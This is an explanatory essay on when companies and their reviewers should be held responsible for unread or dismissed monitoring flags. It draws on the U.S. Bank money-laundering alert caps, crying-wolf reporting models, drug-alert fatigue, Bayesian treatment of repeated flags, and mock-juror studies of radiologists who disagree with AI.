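The bank also suppressed new alerts on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. It therefore missed warnings about some of the accounts it had most reason to watch. A limited review in 2013 found that this practice had hidden about 6,888 useful alerts from just three of the detection rules. The bank also left many of the remaining alerts unread. When a review of wire transfers in June 2013 produced alerts on more than 57,000 customers, the bank examined fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.2%.

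The bank later re-examined part of the period, mostly six-month stretches of 2013 and 2014. It filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of activity that had been hidden by suppressing alerts. Counting late reports that resulted from other failures, it filed over 2,000 on more than $700 million of activity.

### The executive's fine

In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations during his time there. According to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Imposes Its First Penalty on a Bank Compliance Officer* (2020), this was FinCEN's first penalty against a bank compliance officer for his role in a failed compliance programme. The bank had agreed to a combined $613 million in penalties from several authorities. FinCEN's 2018 assessment gives job titles instead of names, so readers can't tell from it alone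 which decisions were LaFontaine's.

Vaught made her mistake within minutes, while U.S. Bank's caps lasted for years and staff warned about them in writing. Vaught faced prison and LaFontaine faced a fine. This seems backwards if blame depends on how much time a person had to think, but the harms were also very different. Murphey's death was traced to a specific drug, whereas nobody can say which crimes the police would have stopped if U.S. Bank had filed its reports on time.

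As in the Target and Capita cases, the laws also differ in what they require prosecutors or regulators to prove. A homicide case starts with a death and works back to an act, so it tends to lead to the person nearest the patient. The Bank Secrecy Act requires a bank to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, so FinCEN could penalise the bank for the caps without proving that they had let any particular launderer escape. A hospital regulator with similar powers could have examined the override policy before anyone died.

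### How large fines can make reports useless

Punishing missed warnings more heavily, as the U.S. Bank case might suggest regulators should, can fail. Takáts (2006) shows how with a mathematical model in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. In the model, a bank can pay to check a transfer and then decide whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, not how strong the evidence was. It fines the bank for not reporting a transfer that it later prosecutes as money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent one.

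Suppose a bank checks 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. (These numbers are invented to illustrate the model.) Each check costs the bank $100 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. The bank will flag 180 transfers, of which 90 are laundering and 90 are innocent. The 820 transfers it doesn't flag will include the other ten cases of laundering.

The government then decides how hard to investigate. Its best effort, measured as the chance of uncovering the truth about a transfer, is:

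effort = q × (ρ × h) / (2 × k)

Here q is the chance that the transfer is laundering, h is the harm laundering does, ρ is the share of that harm a prosecution makes good, and k sets the cost of investigating. Suppose (ρ × h) / (2 × k) is 1.6. If the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transfers, half of them are laundering (q = 0.5), so the government has an 80% chance of uncovering the truth about each one. It puts only about 2% effort into each unreported transfer. It catches about 72 of the 100 launderers.

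If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the government learns nothing from a report. Each transfer has a 10% chance of being laundering, so the government puts 16% effort into each and catches 16 launderers. Its average effort per transfer is the same as before, but it now spreads that effort evenly over legitimate transfers and laundering.

A bank would report every transfer if the fine for failing to report laundering were high enough. When a transfer looks harmless, there is a 1.2% chance that it is laundering and, if it is, a 2% chance that the government would find out. The bank therefore has about a one in 4,200 chance of a fine if it doesn't report. If a report costs $100 to prepare, filing one is cheaper than taking that risk once the fine exceeds about $420,000. With these numbers, a fine below $67,000 would be too low to make checking transfers worthwhile for the bank.

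| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Launderers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't check or report | 0 | 16 |
| $67,000 to $420,000 | Reports suspicious transfers | 180 | 72 |
| Above $420,000 | Reports every transfer | 1,000 | 16 |

Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more harmful crimes harder, which already makes an unreported transfer riskier for the bank. If laundering became 20% more harmful in the example, the highest useful fine would drop from about $420,000 to $350,000. Takáts also proposes charging banks a fee for each report. A $100 fee would double the highest useful fine to about $840,000 but raise the lowest only to about $77,000, giving regulators much more room for error in setting the fine.

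### Whether banks really cry wolf

American figures from that period are consistent with the model. Fines rose steeply, and banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks seemed to be filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the activity was suspicious. But prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001, so the figures don't prove that the extra reports caused the decline.

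Evidence from Italy is mixed. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) studied the years 2009 to 2012, after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgment of risk. It concluded that false reports had probably increased. Its model also suggested that banks had missed fewer real cases, but the study did not measure this directly.

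Both findings can be true, because moderate pressure may improve reporting while heavy pressure ruins it. An inspection also differs from the fine in Takáts's model because inspectors can examine how a bank reached its decisions. A bank that carefully decided not to report a transfer can show them how it decided. FinCEN's case against U.S. Bank concerned caps and staffing, and a bank can fix both without reporting every transfer.

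The worst result in the model also depends on the reports carrying no detail. If the bank could send a reliable score with each report, the government could start with the highest-scoring reports even if the bank reported everything. A company that sorts its flags by score already has this advantage, if the scores are informative.

### Drug alerts that stay switched on

Takáts's bank floods the government with reports because it pays for misses but not for false alarms. Companies that sell drug-warning software to hospitals have a similar incentive because they fear lawsuits over missing warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg explain in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* that these vendors include far too many drug interactions, and that their contracts often prevent hospitals from changing how severe a warning appears.

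Ridgely and Greenberg cite research in which clinicians went ahead with 88% of the orders that had raised an alert. In another study, clinicians considered only one alert in nine helpful. The close match between the two figures suggests that most overrides may be sensible.

The doctor carries much of the legal risk. Courts ask what a prudent physician would have done, and relying on the software is no defence, because the doctor is supposed to use her own judgment. She can't attend to every alert, but the software records each one she overrides, and a patient's lawyer could present that record as proof of carelessness. Ridgely and Greenberg call this a "Catch-22".

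A hospital can be liable too, for instance if it knew of the flaw that caused an injury, or if the law treats it as having known, which is called constructive knowledge. A hospital whose records show doctors overriding nearly nine alerts in ten might struggle to argue that it didn't know.

Fear of lawsuits over missing alerts seems to exceed the actual risk. When Ridgely and Greenberg searched two national databases of jury verdicts, they found perhaps six to eight malpractice claims against doctors over drug interactions in one and none in the other. They also point out that a patient could sue a vendor over too many warnings, arguing that they make the software useless and therefore defective. In *Clinical decision support systems could be modified to reduce “alert fatigue”*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2011) concluded that vendors could issue fewer, better-tailored warnings without a high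 risk of litigation. But even a small risk can make a vendor cautious, because it gains little from removing a useless alert.

As a remedy, Ridgely and Greenberg favour a list of clinically significant interactions that experts agree on. The US government had commissioned such a list from the research organisation RAND and a hospital group. If the profession widely accepted the list, courts would probably treat it as part of the normal standard of care, and doctors would face little extra legal risk over a rare interaction the experts had left out. They are less enthusiastic about giving doctors special legal protection, because they suspect it would be unnecessary if the software worked well and wouldn't help if it worked badly.

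A list of which drug interactions should trigger alerts moves the decision about the threshold from vendors to people who can weigh missed interactions against alert fatigue. A list works best where experts know the dangers in advance. It suits drug interactions better than threats in chat messages, because the same two drugs can be checked in every patient, while whether a sentence is a threat or fiction can depend on the user.

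### The incentive to know less

A company can have a strong incentive to monitor less if its own flags count against it. Suppose ten users of the invented chat company plan attacks in a year. With a monitor, staff stop six of them, but the flags on the other four go unread. If a court awards $5 million for each true flag that the company ignored, the company pays $20 million. Without a monitor, the company has no flags and pays nothing, even though all ten attacks happen.

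Managers inside a company can also avoid knowing about a problem. In December 2012, a new officer in charge of preventing money laundering at U.S. Bank raised concerns by email about transfers that the monitor did not cover. The chief compliance officer dismissed the concerns and scolded him for putting them in writing. In 2013, staff prepared a presentation for the chief executive that warned about the alert caps, and the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps.

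Under the Čelebići rule, failing to seek information is not necessarily a crime, so the rule would leave some of this incentive in place. A legal duty to monitor removes more of it. If the chat company were liable for all ten attacks when it had no monitor, it would owe $50 million, compared with $20 million if it had one. Monitoring would then pay for itself unless it cost more than $30 million.

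American banks already have such a duty. FinCEN says that appointing a compliance officer is not enough if that person lacks the authority, resources or time to do the job. FinCEN used U.S. Bank's decision to end the tests as evidence against the bank. In a civil case, FinCEN needs to prove only reckless disregard or wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge, to show that a bank acted wilfully.

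If a company has a duty to monitor, someone still has to check that it complies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large banks, warned U.S. Bank several times against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff. In 2010 it also recommended an independent check of the software, which the bank did not arrange at the time. The bank's caps on alerts still lasted until 2014, partly because staff avoided telling the regulator about them. One internal memo described the bank's efforts as "smoke and mirrors". A duty to monitor would also require a company that handles private conversations to intrude on many innocent users.

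### Protecting companies that look

Another reply is to protect companies that monitor voluntarily. Takáts suggests supervisors could promise banks with good reporting records a period without fines, so the banks feel less pressure to report everything. Htin would treat compliance with a widely recognised safety standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and notes that a Texas law already protects AI developers who follow certain national frameworks.

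Broad protection of this kind could reward companies whose monitoring is adequate only on paper. U.S. Bank's programme might have looked respectable from a distance, because it had commercial monitoring software, 22 detection rules and a compliance department. Under a narrower rule, the results of a voluntary test would not count against a company for what happened before the test, but the company would have to act on them within a reasonable time. U.S. Bank could then have run its tests safely in 2011, but could not have kept the caps afterwards. However, people harmed before the test might lose their best evidence.

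### When the operator should pay

Lawmakers also have to choose between the company that builds an AI system and the person or organisation that uses it. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor, who gets a recommendation from an AI system and can pay to check whether it is reliable. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the expert can't see how much the developer has spent.

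If the expert is liable for harm, she has the right incentives to check, but the developer has no reason to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may check too little because the developer will pay for the harm. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be worthwhile only if it leads her to check and checking is critical. Once the system is accurate enough without checks, the developer should be liable. In their model, a somewhat better system can also make outcomes worse, because experts may stop checking while checks are still useful.

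The model concerns AI recommendations, which are similar to flags in that someone has to decide whether to trust them. But in the model, one expert decides how much to check and then does the checking. In a company, the manager usually makes that decision and the reviewer does the work. Making the reviewer liable can't get her to read 400 flags in a day when she has time for 90. Making the company liable can change the result, because the manager can hire more reviewers, raise the threshold or buy a better monitor. Holding the reviewer personally liable makes more sense for the 90 flags she does open, where more care could make a difference.

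De Chiara and colleagues also consider a mixed rule, under which the developer pays unless the user failed in a duty to supervise. This would leave even fewer situations in which the user should be liable regardless. The mixed rule would suit a hospital that bought a badly designed alert system but still expected its doctors to read the important warnings. However, a court would have to establish whether somebody really supervised the system, which would be difficult. A log can show that a reviewer opened a flag for ten minutes, but not whether she read it carefully. A manager who feared liability could also tell staff to open every flag just long enough to leave a record.

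## How precision could set the duty to investigate

Overseers need a fair standard they can apply before the harm happens, when they can't yet tell the one true flag from the false ones. Precision helps because it is the chance that investigating a flag will find a real problem. But the overseer also has to consider how bad the problem would be and how much work investigating would take, and people who agree on all of these numbers may still disagree about when a flag counts as notice.

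### Four positions on notice

On the strictest view, every flag gives the company notice. The best argument for this is that the company chose the monitor and its threshold, so it decided in advance which conversations deserved attention. The rule is also easy to apply and gives the company a strong reason to get rid of false alarms. Someone hurt by a flagged user could claim compensation without having to prove how the company ran its queue. This might work as a rule about who pays, but it is much less fair as a rule about blame, because it would condemn even a reviewer who worked as hard as she could.

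Others would count only severe flags and flags a person has confirmed as notice. This gives staff a manageable number to answer for, and nobody can dismiss a confirmed flag as noise. But a flag is confirmed only if somebody looks at it, so a company could avoid notice by not looking. The severity rating also usually comes from the same monitor that raised the false alarms.

A third view is that an overseer has notice only when flags form a pattern. Twenty flags on the same account in a week may be useful evidence even if one flag is almost worthless, and software can count flags without anyone reading them. But this approach would miss attackers who raise only one flag, and it could also single out harmless people who raise many, such as crime novelists.

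Finally, the overseer could owe a reasonable system of triage rather than a correct result on each flag. This seems the fairest of the four, because it judges overseers on what they control and does not punish a careful reviewer for the occasional miss. A regulator can also apply it before anyone is hurt, as the ICO did when it dated Capita's infringement to months before the attack. But a victim whose attacker was in the review queue may get nothing, and a company's procedure could look impressive on paper yet find very little. Courts would also need to decide what "reasonable" means.

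### When the company owes a look

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence in a case about a barge that had sunk in New York Harbor. It is the formula Htin uses, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm times the loss. Flags need one extra term, because reading a flag prevents harm only if the reader recognises the problem and can still stop it. The company would owe a look if:

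p × H × a > c

Here p is the chance that the flag is real, H is the harm if nobody acts on a real flag, a is the chance that investigating averts the harm, and c is the cost of investigating. This version is a proposal, not existing law, but it would not be a radical change. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly fits the existing law on compensation for harm, which needs only targeted refinements.

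At the low threshold in the example of a million agent sessions, precision was 0.9%. Suppose a review costs $20 and has a 50% chance of averting the harm from a real violation. If the violation would do $1,000,000 of harm, the expected benefit of a review is about $4,460, so the company has a duty to investigate. It has no such duty if the harm would be $1,000, because the expected benefit is then only about $4.46. The benefit equals the cost when the harm is about $4,500.

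A flag that is almost certainly false can still create a duty to inquire. With $1,000,000 at stake, spending $20 to check a flag is worthwhile unless the chance that it is real is below one in 25,000. In a 1966 shipping case from Sydney, the Privy Council in London similarly held that a reasonable person would guard against even a very small chance of harm if the possible harm was great enough. The tribunals' standard in General Strugar's case also covers unlikely crimes, but it gives no way to compare the risk with the cost of an inquiry.

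A court should use the values of a and c that a reasonably run company would have. Otherwise a company that took eight days to open its flags could use its own slowness as an excuse, by arguing that checking them would have come too late to help.

The duty to investigate also depends on the cost of the cheapest reasonable method. Suppose the AI filter from the earlier triage example costs ten cents a flag. It left about 504 flags, 72 of them real. Even if each violation did only $1,000 of harm, a $20 human review of one of these flags would have an expected benefit of about $71. The company would spend about $11,100 in total to avert about $36,000 of harm. It would therefore have a duty to run the filter on every flag, but to have a human review only those that remained. As automated review gets cheaper, companies will find it harder to argue that investigating was too expensive.

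### Why acting takes more evidence than looking

A look costs an innocent user some privacy, but a police visit or a closed account can cost far more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a formula for when a court should decide against a defendant, and it can be adapted to interventions. If p is the probability of guilt, the decision is justified when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of acting against an innocent person / cost of not acting against a guilty one

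If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the probability of guilt has to exceed 90% to justify a conviction. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, the threshold is 50%.

A company trying to prevent an attack may need less certainty than a court. Suppose that sending the police to the wrong door does $100,000 of harm, counting fear, police time and the risk that someone gets hurt, and that sending them to the right door prevents $500,000 of harm on average. The company should then call the police if a flag is more than about 17% likely to be real. If the likelihood is only 0.9%, the company should investigate the flag itself without calling the police.

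Milder measures need less evidence. If pausing an account for a day costs an innocent user $50, the formula would justify a pause at 0.9% precision, even before anyone reads the flag. Reading the flag first is still better when there is time, because a $20 review spares nearly all innocent users the pause.

Opening a flag also gives the reviewer evidence for the next decision. If the reviewer opens flag 312 and reads the plan for the fire, the chance that the flag is real might rise from one in 400 to well above 17%.

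### When reviewers can't read every flag that passes

In the invented chat company, one flag in 400 is real. With $1,000,000 at stake, opening a flag has an expected benefit of about $1,250, so all 400 flags pass the test. But the reviewer has time for only 90, so each flag she opens takes the place of another. She can't have a duty to open all 400, only to choose sensibly which 90 to open.

The overseer should start with the flags that offer the greatest expected benefit for her time, which may not be the ones most likely to be real. If investigating would avert the same share of either loss, a flag with a 0.5% chance of a $1,000,000 loss has ten times the expected benefit of one with a 5% chance of a $10,000 loss. The company should also set aside some time for a random sample, or it will never learn whether the low scores are right.

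The company is harder to excuse than the reviewer. If she reads 90 of the 400 flags at random, there is a 77.5% chance that the real one is among the 310 she leaves. Reading those would cost $6,200 and avert about $387,500 of harm on average. On these numbers, the reviewer did nothing wrong by going home, but the company should have hired more reviewers or bought a better monitor.

Average precision can hide large differences between flags, so a company doesn't always have to read every flag. Of the 10,089 flags at the low threshold, 1,080 would also pass the middle one, and 7.4% of those are real. Only 0.11% of the other 9,009 are real. Suppose each violation does $20,000 of harm. Reading one of the higher-scoring flags has an expected benefit of about $741, and reading one of the others about $11. A company that used the average of 0.9% would value reading any flag at $89, and would read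 9,009 flags that weren't worth $20 each to read.

### How flags on one source add up

Several flags on one account or agent can be much stronger evidence than one. The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior and posterior odds are the odds that the problem is real before and after a flag. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a flag if the problem is real, divided by the chance of a flag if it isn't. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 90.

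Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone planning an attack, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. One flag multiplies the odds by 90, which gives a probability of 0.9%. A second independent flag raises the probability to 45%, and a third raises it to 99%. In the earlier example, the company would only have to look at the account after one flag, but it could justify calling the police after two.

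The number of flags is hard to interpret without the number of checks. Three flags in three checks give a precision of 99%, but a harmless account with 300 conversations would get about three flags by chance. The 377 flags that Adam Raine's parents allege would be easier to interpret if we knew how many messages he sent, though chance alone would not explain why the flags became so much more frequent.

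### Repeated flags with a shared cause

That calculation works only if the flags are independent, meaning that one false flag on a harmless account doesn't make another more likely. Often they aren't. If a monitor wrongly flags a crime novelist as an arsonist on Monday, it will probably do so again on Tuesday.

Suppose one harmless user in 200 writes crime fiction, and the monitor flags these users as often as it flags real attackers. It flags other harmless users less often, so the overall false positive rate is still 1%.

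| Flags in a row on one account | Chance it is real if errors are independent | Chance it is real with the novelists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 45% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 99% | 2.0% |

Even after a hundred flags, the chance that the user is an attacker would be only 2%, because there are about 50 novelists for every attacker and the monitor can't distinguish them. The flags show that the user is one or the other, and only an investigation can determine which. With $1,000,000 at stake, the company would still have a duty to investigate, but it would be a mistake to call the police because of the number of flags.

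Even a rare shared fault can limit what repeated evidence proves. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this for police line-ups. They assumed that a witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In a faulty line-up, such as one where the suspect is conspicuous, a witness picks out the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely before any witness is asked. If 1% of line-ups are faulty, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. If one in 10,000 is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because so much agreement suggests that the line-up was faulty.

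Adding a second AI model may not solve the problem, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

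Exam questions and forecasts differ from monitoring, so these figures don't show how often two monitors raise the same false alarm. A company can measure that by running both monitors on transcripts it knows are harmless. If each flags 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag the same transcript about once in 10,000. If they instead flag the same 50 in 10,000, their agreement raises the chance of a real problem to only about 1.6%, assuming they still catch real problems independently.

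Evidence from a different source is more useful than another flag from the same monitor. Jane Doe's email to OpenAI did not come from the software that had flagged her stalker's account, so a quirk of that software could not explain both the email and the flag. At Target, two different products detected a problem on the same server. To judge whether several flags are stronger evidence than one, an overseer should ask what harmless explanation would account for all of them.

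### How mock jurors judge people who disagree with AI

American juries often decide whether someone was negligent, and a correct warning from an AI system seems to make them harsher. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 laypeople read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other over a missed abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about an AI system that had read the same scan. The table gives results for the brain scan.

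| What participants learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | One third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly three quarters |

In a fifth group, participants learned that the AI had found the abnormality and how often its flags were wrong. Bernstein says that people who knew this error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), he suggests that people are otherwise prone to "magical thinking about AI" and overestimate its accuracy.

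*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. The 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had missed, with the same brain damage to the patient in both versions. When the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

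It is hard to tell why the second reading helped. Jurors may have seen it as extra care, or thought an opinion formed before the AI's result was more honest. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem. Reading each conversation twice would also make a queue of 400 flags even harder to clear.

Harsh judgments also have a downside. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists have an incentive never to disagree with AI, and that patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests. The equivalent for a reviewer of flagged conversations would be to escalate every doubtful flag.

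German laypeople and physicians show this harshness too. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American laypeople, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. All three groups thought it less reasonable for a doctor to reject AI advice that matched standard care than to accept it. On a seven-point scale, American laypeople gave accepting the advice an average of 5.45 and rejecting it 4.74, while physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice seemed about equally reasonable. German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so replacing jurors with experts might not remove the penalty for disagreeing with AI.

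### What jurors' reactions can show

These experiments can help a hospital or company predict which facts will matter in court. They also give a good reason to tell jurors how often a system's warnings are wrong. But they can't show how much blame is fair. A radiologist who ignores a correct warning may deserve some extra blame, since the warning was a reason to look again. How much extra blame depends on the warning's precision, so people who don't know the precision can't adjust the blame to match.

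How jurors divide blame can also depend on whom they are allowed to blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system was not a legal person and could not be at fault. Although the facts of the accident had not changed, some of the AI's share then moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

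The radiology participants also judged a person who had looked at the scan and reached the wrong conclusion. That person is more like the reviewers at Target, or those who handled the Tumbler Ridge account, than someone with 310 unread flags. None of these experiments described a flood of warnings, so it is still unclear how jurors would react to one.

### Hindsight

A court usually sees the flag that turned out to be true but not the false ones around it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a specialist who missed it.

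*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* shows how the cases that reach a court could mislead it. The study tested an AI tool on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 24 instances the AI reported a fracture that wasn't there, and most of the radiologists correctly disagreed. In three instances the AI found a real fracture, and most of them wrongly disagreed. So when most radiologists rejected the AI's finding, they were right 24 times out of 27. But only the three missed fractures would be likely to lead to a lawsuit, and in each of those the radiologists would look careless for rejecting the finding of a seemingly reliable AI.

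An investigator can reduce this bias by asking other reviewers to work through the original queue without telling them what happened. If eight of ten careful reviewers also close flag 312, it is hard to blame the person who closed it on Monday. Reviewers in the test will know that something is probably wrong and will be more suspicious than usual, so the investigator should also give them queues with no true flag.

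The inquiry rule also helps, because it uses the chance and size of the harm as they appeared beforehand. An investigator could still be tempted to choose a high p after the fire, so it is safer to use estimates the company wrote down before it.

### Precision that is unknown or manipulated

Companies often don't know the precision of their flags, but they don't always need an exact figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends trying a range of plausible values to see whether the conclusion changes. If precision is between 0.1% and 5% and the harm is $1,000,000, a look has an expected benefit of $500 to $25,000, so the company has a duty to look either way. If the harm is $5,000, the expected benefit is $2.50 to $125, and the company would need a better estimate of precision before it could decide.

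For the worst harms, it is very hard to prove that flags aren't worth reading. A company that reads 300 random flags and finds nothing can be about 95% confident only that precision is below 1%. For a harm of $1,000,000, a $20 review stops being worthwhile when precision falls below one in 25,000. To show that precision is that low with the same confidence, the company would have to read about 75,000 flags without finding a real one, which would cost $1.5 million. When lives are at stake, the fact that nearly all flags are false is therefore a weak excuse for reading none of them.

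A company could also lower its precision on purpose by adding thousands of worthless flags. A court can guard against this by measuring precision among flags with similar scores. In the example, 7.4% of the higher-scoring flags are real, however many low-scoring ones the company adds. Capping alerts, as U.S. Bank did, is harder to detect because the missing flags are never counted. A court should therefore also ask for tests of activity just below the threshold.

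Even an honest company has to decide which flags count as similar. Flag 312 is one of 400 flags, of which one is real. It might also be one of ten that mention a date and an address, or one of three from users who have searched for petrol. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. A company will probably prefer a broad group, and a victim's lawyer a narrow one. A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest group that the company could have identified at the time and that had enough reviewed flags to estimate precision.

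### Harms that are hard to price

At 0.9% precision, the inquiry rule only requires an overseer to decide whether the harm is worse than losing about $4,500. The answer is obviously yes for a murder and no for a formatting error. The overseer doesn't have to put a dollar value on a death or on the fear of being stalked, which many people object to doing. The rule is less helpful for harms such as insults or a single threatening message, where reasonable people could disagree.

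Privacy is harder to include. At 0.9% precision, reviewers read about 111 harmless conversations for each real problem. If each intrusion counts as $100 of harm, the harm a problem must threaten to justify a review rises from about $4,500 to nearly $27,000. Adding up harms and benefits also hides the fact that the people who lose privacy are usually not the people the review protects. A company may therefore have a good reason to leave some conversations unread even if the total benefit of reading them is positive.

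The law professor Laurence Tribe worried in 1971 that formulas would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical and forget their humanising function. That is a good reason not to let the formula decide a case by itself. But a manager who sets a threshold already trades off missed harms against reviewers' time, and writing down the numbers lets other people challenge that choice.

### Whether statistics can justify blame

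Suppose a bus injures a pedestrian and nobody knows which company owns it, but the Blue Company runs 75% of the buses on that road. Many people think it would be wrong to hold the Blue Company liable on that evidence alone, although it probably owned the bus. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think the evidence has to concern this particular bus, while others think the reluctance is a bias, since witnesses are often less reliable than statistics.

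Ross (2020), in *Legal proof and statistical conjunctions*, argues that the reluctance weakens as independent statistics accumulate. Suppose the tyre marks match 90% of the Blue Company's buses but only 5% of its rival's, and a hubcap found on the road matches 96% of Blue's buses and 2% of the rival's. If the two are independent, the chance that the bus was Blue's is over 99.9%, and refusing to compensate the pedestrian seems hard to defend. Similarly, three independent flags may be enough to ban a user, even if one seems a poor reason to do so.

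The objection is much weaker against a duty to look, because opening a flag doesn't accuse anyone. Doctors order tests for unlikely diseases based on statistics, and few people think this wrongs the patient.

It has more force when a court blames an overseer for a particular injury. The company's own records may show that it failed to investigate, but the victim usually also has to prove that investigating would probably have prevented the harm. If investigating had only a 50% chance of preventing it, the victim can't show that prevention was more likely than not. A company could then break the inquiry rule thousands of times without owing any victim anything.

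A regulator can avoid this problem by fining the company for the unread queue. Courts could also award damages for part of the loss. In a 1980 Californian case, a drug had caused a woman's cancer but nobody could tell which company had made the drug, so the court used the manufacturers' market shares to help decide who was liable. By analogy, an overseer who wasted a 50% chance of preventing an injury might pay for half of the loss.

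### The records an outsider would need

To apply any of this fairly, an outsider has to know what the overseer could have known at the time. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports advice from the law professor Michelle Mello that hospitals should carefully document which version of an AI model they use. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, so they also need a record of who those people were. For an overseer of a monitor, the most useful records would be:

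- the version of the monitor and any filters, the threshold, and who approved each change and why
- the score, category and time of every flag, including flags that software discarded or suppressed
- the precision of each kind of flag, with the number of flags that people read and how they chose them
- the queue as the reviewer saw it, including its order, its length and the other flags on the same source
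- who opened each flag, for how long, what they decided and their reason
- the number of reviewers on each shift, their training, their targets, and any requests for more staff
- the results of tests with known cases, including how many each reviewer missed
- the company's estimates of the harm from a miss and the cost of a review, with the date it made them

The date on each record matters because a company that writes its reasons after an accident can make almost any threshold look sensible. Records of requests for more staff are especially useful for telling a reviewer's mistakes from a manager's, as at Capita and U.S. Bank.

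Companies may be reluctant to keep records that a victim's lawyer could later use. To counter this, if a company failed to measure its monitor's precision, a court could assume that the flags were as reliable as the evidence plausibly allows. Keeping records would then usually be safer for the company than not keeping them. The records would contain private conversations, most of them harmless, so the company should delete the text of old false alarms after a fixed period and keep only the scores, the decisions and the reasons.
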